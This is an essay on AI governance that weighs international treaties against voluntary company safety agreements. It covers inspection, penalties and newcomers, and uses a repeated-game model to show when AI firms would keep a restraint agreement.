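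The statement suits China's interests. Amodei's plan would begin with companies in democratic countries, whereas China has a vote in the United Nations. General support for global governance also commits China to very little. Its government did not agree even to the Seoul ministers' statement, which only planned work on shared thresholds.

The American government wants no international rules. Qazinform's *Trump and AI leaders sign voluntary AI safety pact* reports that it has argued heavy restrictions could weaken the country's technological lead, particularly over China. The article also reports that twenty countries and the European Union had recently called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, and for discussion of a possible international oversight body. Britain hopes to pursue a global agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027.

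Almost all frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. A treaty without those two governments could still restrict which models companies sell in the member states, as the EU already does in its own market. It could not stop a company in California or Beijing from training a model and using it internally.

### When a non-binding agreement works better

Lawyers compare international agreements by how binding the promises are, how precise they are, and whether the parties have given a third party authority to interpret and apply them. "Hard" law ranks high on all three, and "soft" law ranks lower on one or more.

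| | How binding | How precise | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Not legally binding | Each company sets its own thresholds | None |
| Certification of countries | National trade laws supply the force | Minimum standards, still to be agreed | International AI Organization |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Binding on states | Numerical limits on training | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

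The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal treat the form of an agreement as a choice in their essay in *International Law* (Ku and Diehl 2009). Hard law makes a promise more credible, but softer agreements are easier to reach, leave room to learn when the future is uncertain, let governments keep more of their independence, and help parties with different aims to compromise.

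Uncertainty is a good argument for the Seoul commitments, since a treaty that set thresholds in 2024 might have set the wrong ones. Sixteen companies could also make commitments within months, whereas states can take many years to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

One argument for soft agreements between states is that they spare governments from a foreign authority. This argument does not apply to companies, which have no sovereignty to protect. Soft agreements mainly spare companies from outside checks on their products, which is a weaker reason for the public to accept them.

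Soft agreements can also lead to hard ones. Ku and Diehl describe a range of legal forms that build on one another, and give the example of the continental shelf, where states wrote their customary practice into a convention. The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 similarly drew on the companies' safety frameworks. But customary international law grows out of the behaviour of states, so a practice that companies followed for decades would still need a government to turn it into law.

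Governments have options between a company agreement and a full treaty, such as the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose. They say it would not need new treaty powers, because countries would comply to keep their access to markets. A group of governments could start it by passing matching national laws.

### What a treaty supplies

A treaty can do six things that matter for frontier AI, and companies could do some of them without one.

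| Function | Under a treaty | Under an agreement between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | States owe duties to one another and pass them on through domestic law | Contracts and arbitration, within competition law |
| Inspection | Governments can search for hidden chips and data centres | Companies can open their own models and records |
| Penalties | Lost trade and sanctions | Lost reputation, or damages under a contract |
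| Newcomers | Every company in the member states | Only companies that sign |
| A new owner or chief executive | The state stays bound until it withdraws | Contracts usually continue; public promises depend on the new management |
| Contrary orders from a home government | The government itself is bound | No protection |

#### Legal force

The legal scholar Guzman (2003) lists three ways for states to make a promise more credible. They can put it in a formal treaty, accept mandatory dispute resolution, or set up monitoring. Each gives a state more to lose by breaking the promise.

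Companies can agree to arbitration and independent inspectors, as garment brands did in Bangladesh, and such a contract partly replaces a formal treaty. But companies cannot become equal parties under international law, which works between states. Ku and Diehl give the example of a multinational company that may have certain international protections, though only its home state might be able to assert them in an international forum.

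Legal force alone does not make an agreement effective. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others that Trager and colleagues cite, found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to succeed. An AI treaty without inspection or trade measures might therefore achieve little more than the companies' promises.

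#### Inspection

Companies can give outsiders access, as Anthropic has done with METR's staff. They could also improve on the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. In forestry, more than forty organisations certify companies under Forest Stewardship Council standards, and a separate body accredits the certifiers. AI developers could fund a similar system without waiting for governments.

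An evaluator inside Anthropic cannot find out what is happening at a company that has not invited her. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, governments would look for the chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence and police agencies would search for clusters outside these facilities using supply records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers.

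Scher and colleagues judged that asking owners to submit their chips voluntarily would not give enough assurance. Some owners would refuse. Even if all the known owners agreed, China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, and the United States would assume the same about China. An agreement between companies has this weakness in all its provisions, because no company has the legal power to search another's premises.

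One drawback of state inspection is that governments fear foreign inspectors will take industrial secrets. Trager and colleagues say this is believed to have happened through the International Atomic Energy Agency, so they propose that national regulators inspect the companies and international staff assess the regulators. A frontier developer may find it easier to admit a private evaluator it trusts than a foreign official.

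#### Penalties

Aviation shows how states can enforce a standard without an international police force. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency does not punish anyone, but American regulators can ban a country's airlines from the United States if they find that the country falls short of the agency's standards. Governments can also act alone within this system. In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from there crashed shortly after take-off.

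Trager and colleagues would copy this for AI and add a rule that a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Normally, governments that want to punish a violator must first coordinate, and each hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply automatically unless governments coordinated to stop them.

Companies have far fewer ways than states to punish one another for breaking an agreement. They could expel a member and explain why, but agreeing to stop doing business with it would risk breaking competition law. Customers can reward good behaviour in some markets. For example, wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council can fetch a higher price. But a firm that buys an AI model to write software gains little from knowing that the same model will not help someone make a pathogen, because everybody shares the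 benefit.

Outside penalties may also weaken the parties' own reasons for keeping their word. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites some evidence of this from contracts between individuals. A developer that knows the exact fine might, for example, come to treat it as the price of an early release. It is unclear how far this evidence applies to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is a reason not to rely on fines alone.

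#### Newcomers

A treaty covers every company in its member states, including those not yet founded, while a company agreement covers only the companies that signed it. This difference would matter less if frontier AI development stayed as concentrated as it is now.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 10²² in a little over four years. Many more companies could afford it by then, and a promise by today's leading companies would not bind the newcomers.

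A treaty between states, like an agreement between companies, can be undermined by developers outside it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause without China would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries would last perhaps a couple of years if they could not enforce it elsewhere. Governments can respond by blocking chip sales to countries outside the treaty, which AI companies could do only if chipmakers joined them. NVIDIA has signed safety promises alongside its customers, but none of those promises limits whom it may supply.

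Bremmer and Suleyman contrast AI with climate change, where every country's effort adds to the total, and argue that in AI a single careless company or country could undo everyone else's restraint. Their argument is more persuasive for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, than for models that their developers can switch off.

#### A new owner or chief executive

A treaty commits the state, so a new president or prime minister inherits it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A government can still leave, as North Korea did.

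A company's public promise depends on its current managers. SpaceX took xAI's place when officials met the signatories of the White House accord in December. The officials evidently treated SpaceX as bound by the promise, but it had no legal duty to accept it. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause after less than two and a half years, even without a change of leadership.

Company commitments can outlast government policies. The promises that companies made to President Biden survived the repeal of his executive order on AI. But an executive order is much easier to cancel than a treaty, so this is only weak evidence that company promises are durable.

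A treaty can also be too hard to change. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Companies could adopt the same rule in a contract. This would be stricter than the Seoul text, under which each company may revise its own thresholds and explain afterwards.

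#### Contrary orders from a home government

Agreements between companies cannot give one state a claim against another. When the White House reportedly wanted new models kept from British testers, the companies' promises gave them no legal ground to refuse. A treaty might not have stopped the request, but it would have let Britain complain to Washington rather than to two companies.

Chinese developers are in an even weaker position because, as Bremmer and Suleyman put it, China has integrated its technology companies into the fabric of the state. Zhipu could hardly keep a promise to a foreign government if Beijing ordered it not to.

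Even a treaty may not cover military AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds comparable exclusions across the countries it covers. Trager and colleagues also limit their proposal to civilian AI, arguing that arms control is slower and should not delay civilian regulation. Under a treaty like that, a government could order a developer to build a military model that the developer could not lawfully release.

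### A repeated game between AI companies

Companies might keep an agreement without any of this if breaking it would cost them more than they would gain. A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates when that could happen.

Suppose *n* equal firms agree to hold back and share a prize of *V* = 12 in every period, so that each receives *V/n*. A firm that secretly breaks the agreement receives the whole prize for the *L* periods before the others detect it. The agreement then ends and all the firms race. They share the prize again, but racing costs each of them *c* = 6 per period. δ is the weight a firm gives to the next period. If δ is 0.8, a profit of 10 in the next period is worth 8 now.

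A firm that keeps the agreement for ever earns (*V/n*)/(1 − δ). A firm that breaks it earns *V* for *L* periods and *V/n* − *c* in every period after that, which comes to:

[*V*(1 − δ^L) + δ^L(*V/n* − *c*)]/(1 − δ)

Let *G* = *V* − *V/n*, the breaker's extra gain in each period before detection. Comparing the two totals and rearranging, keeping the agreement pays if:

δ^L ≥ *G*/(*G* + *c*)

With three firms, each earns 4 per period under the agreement, so *G* is 8. If the others detect a breach after one period, a firm has no incentive to break the agreement when δ is at least 8/14, or about 0.57. A firm with δ = 0.7 would earn about 13.3 in total by keeping the agreement and 7.3 by breaking it, while a less patient firm with δ = 0.5 would earn 8 by keeping it and 10 by breaking it.

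| Firms | Periods before detection | Cost of racing | Lowest δ at which keeping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 4 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.95 |

Having fewer signatories makes an agreement only slightly easier to sustain. Going from three firms to twelve raises the required discount factor δ by only 0.08, and with one-period detection it never exceeds 0.67, however many firms join. The usual argument for company agreements, that only a few firms need to sign, is therefore weaker than it looks. A better argument is that a few firms are easier to monitor.

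Slow detection does much more damage. If three firms need four periods to notice a breach, δ must be at least 0.87. If a period is the 48 days between Anthropic's two releases in the autumn of 2026, four periods are about six months, easily long enough for a company to train a model in secret. Embedded evaluators would shorten this delay, which gives companies a selfish reason to accept them, provided that their rivals do too.

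In the rows with a cost of 2, an outsider, such as a developer in a country that has not joined, races whatever the signatories do. The signatories then bear much of the cost of racing even while they keep their agreement, so its collapse would add only 2 to their costs, not 6, and they have less to lose by cheating. With three firms and quick detection, the required δ rises from 0.57 to 0.80. In this example, one such outsider has a larger effect than nine additional members.

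A law or treaty could add a penalty to the game, such as a single fine that a regulator imposes when the other firms detect a breach. With three firms, one-period detection and an outsider racing, a fine of about 9.3 would bring the required δ back down to 0.57, and that fine is less than the prize for a single period. A penalty much smaller than the EU's maximum might therefore be enough to deter some breaches, but only if somebody detects them and the regulator can enforce the penalty against the firm.

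### What the game leaves out

The value of δ, the weight a firm gives to the next period, depends on the firm's patience and on whether it expects the race to continue. A firm may believe that a short lead could settle the race for good, leaving no later periods in which rivals could punish it. If it would normally give the next period a weight of 0.95 but sees a one in three chance of such a decisive lead, its effective δ is about 0.63. This is just enough for an agreement between three firms with quick detection, but not for one between twelve. Developers who expect AI to improve itself rapidly have the strongest reason to believe that a short lead could be decisive.

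Firms in the game cannot quit, even though each would lose 5 per period with twelve racing. In reality, some would give up. If a firm could leave and earn nothing, the worst punishment would be losing its share of the prize. The required δ would then be 0.67 for three firms and 0.92 for twelve, so having few firms would matter far more than the table suggests.

The model's firms are also equally matched, unlike real ones. A company that is behind has a small share to lose and may have the most to gain from a secret training run. The leading company may like an agreement because it keeps that company ahead. An agreement that both would keep might need to give the lagging company something, such as access to the leader's safety research or computing power.

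Detection in the game is never wrong, but Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests suggests that real monitoring would produce false alarms. If firms wrongly believed that someone had cheated in one period out of twenty, an agreement under which they punished every alarm would last twenty 48-day periods on average, or less than three years, even if no firm ever broke it. Firms would need a way to investigate alarms before retaliating, which arbitrators or a joint technical body could provide.

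The threat to race may not be believable either. Racing would hurt the firms that carry out the threat as well as the one they are punishing, so they would be tempted to forgive the breach and resume the agreement. A firm that expected this would be less deterred from cheating.

The prize includes only what the firms earn, not harm to the public, so an agreement could be stable and still permit models that are too dangerous if the firms agreed on too high a limit. Economists use the same kind of game to explain how cartels remain stable, even though cartels do not serve the public.

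Finally, no government takes part in the game, so no firm that wants to keep the agreement is ever ordered to race.
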